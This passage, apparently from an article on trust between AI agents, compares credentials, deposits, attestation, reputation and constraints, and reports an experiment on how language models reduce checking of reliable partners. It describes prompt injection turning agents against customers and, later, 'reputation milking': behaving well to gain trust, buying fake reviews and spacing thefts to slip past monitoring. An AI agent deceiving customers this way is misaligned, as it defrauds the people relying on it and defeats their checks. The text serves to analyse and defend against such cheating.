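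### Six reasons to trust a stranger

Hu and Rong distinguish six kinds of evidence or protection that agents can rely on. Each stops some forms of cheating and leaves room for others:

| Kind | What it consists of | What it stops | How a cheat gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | Impersonation and false qualifications | Finds a careless issuer, or changes its behaviour afterwards |
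| Claim | The agent's own description, such as an agent card | Very little, though it helps others find the agent | Lies |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what the agent did | False reports about a computation | Proves only the steps that look good, or faithfully runs a harmful program |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if caught | Cheating that gains less than the expected penalty | Avoids detection, or colludes with whoever judges disputes |
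| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | Repeated bad work | Buys reviews, starts again under a new name, or waits for a large deal |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent is able to do | Damage beyond the limits | Escapes the limits, or misuses what they allow |

Unlike the other five, constraints work without anyone having to predict the agent. They can also protect an owner whose agent is easy to exploit. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the owner signs a mandate that can include a spending limit. Such a limit, enforced by ordinary software, would have stopped the buyer agent in Zhu and colleagues' market from overspending on the iPhone.

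A good reputation is weaker evidence of trustworthiness for a language model than for most other software. An attacker can hide instructions in text the model reads (prompt injection) and turn an agent with a spotless record against its own customers. The record shows how the agent treated people who weren't attacking it. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites earlier work that warned against relying on a language model alone for security, and builds on designs whose checks run separately from the model.

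Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They would require proof and stakes for actions that could do serious harm, and use reputation mainly to choose among agents that have passed the other checks. They compared the mechanisms in theory and didn't test any combination of them.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a translation agent can gain $200 by delivering an unchecked draft as finished work, and the buyer catches this 25% of the time. A deposit deters the agent only if

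probability of detection × deposit > gain from cheating

With a deposit of $500, the agent expects to forfeit $125 if it cheats, so it still comes out $75 ahead on average. The deposit has to be more than $800 to make cheating unprofitable. If the agent also has to pay back the $200 when caught, it expects to lose 0.25 × (deposit + 200), and a deposit above $600 is enough.

Deposits must be larger when the buyer's check makes mistakes. If it also rejects 5% of honest translations, cheating raises the risk of losing the deposit by only 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. Without refunds, the deposit then has to exceed $1,000, and an honest agent loses an average of at least $50 per job to false accusations. Honest translators who earn less than that per job will leave. Hu and Rong add that large deposits favour wealthy sellers.

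The agent could also use one deposit for many customers. If $1,000 covers ten jobs at once, the agent can cheat on all ten, gain $2,000 and lose at most $1,000. Each customer therefore needs to know what else the deposit covers.

Someone also has to decide whether the agent cheated. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that a contract hold the agent's deposit and treat the work as acceptable unless the buyer objects within a fixed period. To object, the buyer has to put up a matching deposit, which discourages false complaints. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who gets the money. The buyer still has to look for cheating, and like Alice, it has less reason to check once cheating is rare.

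Deposits don't deter attackers who are willing to lose money to cause damage, or those who can gain more from one theft than any practical deposit would cover.

### Proving one fact and keeping the rest private

Alice and DupocBot both needed evidence that the other side was running the program it had shown. Hardware attestation can provide it:

1. The agent runs in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside.
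2. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the owner can't copy.
3. The counterparty checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it tested.

The fingerprint has to cover a language model's prompt and sampling settings as well as its weights. Otherwise, Bobble could attest the right model and still instruct it to steal Alice's money.

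A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that analyses a confidential dataset and proves that it calculated the result correctly, so its customer never has to see the data. The customer can check the proof quickly, though producing one can take a lot of computation.

Both methods show that a program ran as specified, but not that the program is good. KataGo would still have lost its rings of stones if it had run in an enclave with every move attested. An attacker may also be able to infer an enclave's secrets from side effects such as timing, or tamper with its hardware before delivery.

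An agent must also choose carefully which fact to prove. A buyer that proves at the start that it can pay $100 reveals its budget. It would do better to agree on a price first and then prove that it can pay that amount.

Two agents could in principle negotiate inside an enclave, which could serve as the secure environment that DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested. In the bicycle sale, the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $40. Each enters its limit, and a program in the enclave announces only the price halfway between them, $70. The buyer knows the rule and its own limit, so it can work out that the seller's limit was 2 × 70 − 100 = $40. The enclave therefore doesn't keep the seller's limit secret from the buyer, which matters if the two deal again.

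The rule also gives both sides a reason to lie. By entering $60 instead of $40, the seller raises the price to $80. If both sides exaggerate too much, they lose a deal that would have suited them. The enclave can keep the limits hidden during the negotiation, but it can't make the agents enter them truthfully.

### How language models learn to stop checking

Others may check a counterparty less if it has a good record, which can give it another advantage. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this by charging for checks and counting how many each model bought.

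Four agents had to escape from a room by finding a four-part password. Each agent knew the answer to one part. For the other parts, it could see only which agents had endorsed an answer. In each round, an agent could pass, spend one of its four coins to work out another part for itself, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password freed everyone still alive, and a wrong one killed the volunteer. If no agent volunteered, the game eliminated one at random. Each survivor's score was the number of coins it had left.

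Three of the agents were copies of the model being tested. The fourth followed a script that determined when it gave wrong answers. Nobody announced its mistakes, so the others had to infer them from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death. As a baseline, Chen used copies of the same model that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game by the three copies together:

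| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always correct | Change | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

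The four more capable models checked far less once they had seen that their partners were reliable. Much of the drop came from fewer checks on the other copies, which also had good records, so these percentages don't measure trust in the scripted partner alone. But checks on that partner fell too. Opus went from roughly 1.2 checks on the partner per game at baseline (24.3% of its checks) to roughly 0.16 after a clean record (12.3%).

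Chen reports that after a partner failed once at the start, Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to check much more often than they did with a partner that was always correct. Sonnet checked equally often in both cases. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept that share at about a quarter and spread the rest of their checks over teammates that had not failed.

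When the partner failed in the fourth and fifth games, after three good ones, Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game and Sonnet 2.87, more than either made with a partner that never failed. Most models checked somewhat less as the partner answered correctly again, but they usually didn't return to their lowest rate of checking within the 11 games. Recovery was also less complete when failures came close together. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after failures in the first two games, but only 24% after failures in the first and fifth, about the same as after a single failure. Chen suggests that the models remember a simple story about each partner, and that two failures in a row fit the story of an unreliable one. The models may also have missed the second failure when it came later, since nobody told them about it.

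GPT-5.1 had the highest average score in every scenario and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. Almost all of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password. Constant checking can therefore be dangerous, especially in this game, where the rules killed agents that waited. The scripted partner also went back to giving correct answers after every run of failures, so agents benefited from forgiving it. Chen tested each condition with only five or ten runs of games, and none of the partners was trying to exploit anyone.

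### Building a record in order to cheat

An exploiter would choose when to fail, behaving well until others trust it with something worth stealing. Hu and Rong call this reputation milking. Suppose the translation agent makes a $2 profit on each of 50 small jobs, and a customer then pays it $5,000 in advance for a large one. If it disappears with the money, it gains $5,000 on top of the $100 it earned while building its record.

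A cheating agent may not have to do the small jobs. At the median cost on Base, 50 fake reviews would cost about 14 cents. It could also buy a record that someone else earned honestly, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the reviews stay attached to the agent's number.

An agent's record works like a deposit if cheating would lose the agent valuable future business. But the agent can't lose more than the cost of replacing the record, so if a replacement costs 14 cents, the record deters almost no cheating.

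A good record can also make a real deposit less effective. Suppose the agent has put up $500 and customers check 20% of its work, which deters any theft worth less than $100. If they reduce their checks by 85%, as GPT-5.1 did with reliable partners, they check 3% of the work and deter only thefts worth less than $15. Chen's results suggest that the agent should also space out its thefts, at least against models like Sonnet. A customer could look for unusual behaviour, as the receiver in the ultimatum game did, but a single large theft is over before there is a pattern to notice.

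Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which new agents are closely supervised and limited in the size of their transactions, while agents with good reputations work with little intervention. This reduces what a stranger can steal, but a cheat can still behave well until it is trusted with larger transactions. They warn that an agent can inflate its record by taking only easy, low-risk tasks. They suggest separate signed credentials for different kinds of work, so that a record of accurate translations wouldn't qualify an agent to handle money.

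The proposal would also withdraw an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation suddenly dropped. If reputation were measured by the averages in ERC-8004, a competitor could trigger this by posting one extreme review for a fraction of a cent. Permissions would have to depend on evidence that is harder to fake.

Hu and Rong would base the checks mainly on what the agent is about to do. An agent would need little evidence to search public information and a modest deposit to make small reversible payments. For a high-stakes transaction, it would need strong proof and a deposit or insurance covering the worst possible loss, however good its reputation. Tomašev and colleagues also want separate permission for each high-stakes task, so the two proposals differ most over routine work. Neither has been tested against agents that build a record in order to cheat.

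A customer can combine these ideas by limiting how much the agent could take before the next possible check. With a $500 deposit and a 20% chance of detection, that limit should stay below $100. The customer could split the $5,000 job into stages worth less than $100 each and pay for each after delivery. A good record could justify a higher limit if the agent also put up a larger deposit, but the customer should keep checking. Some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be split up or undone, so the customer has to check before the agent acts.
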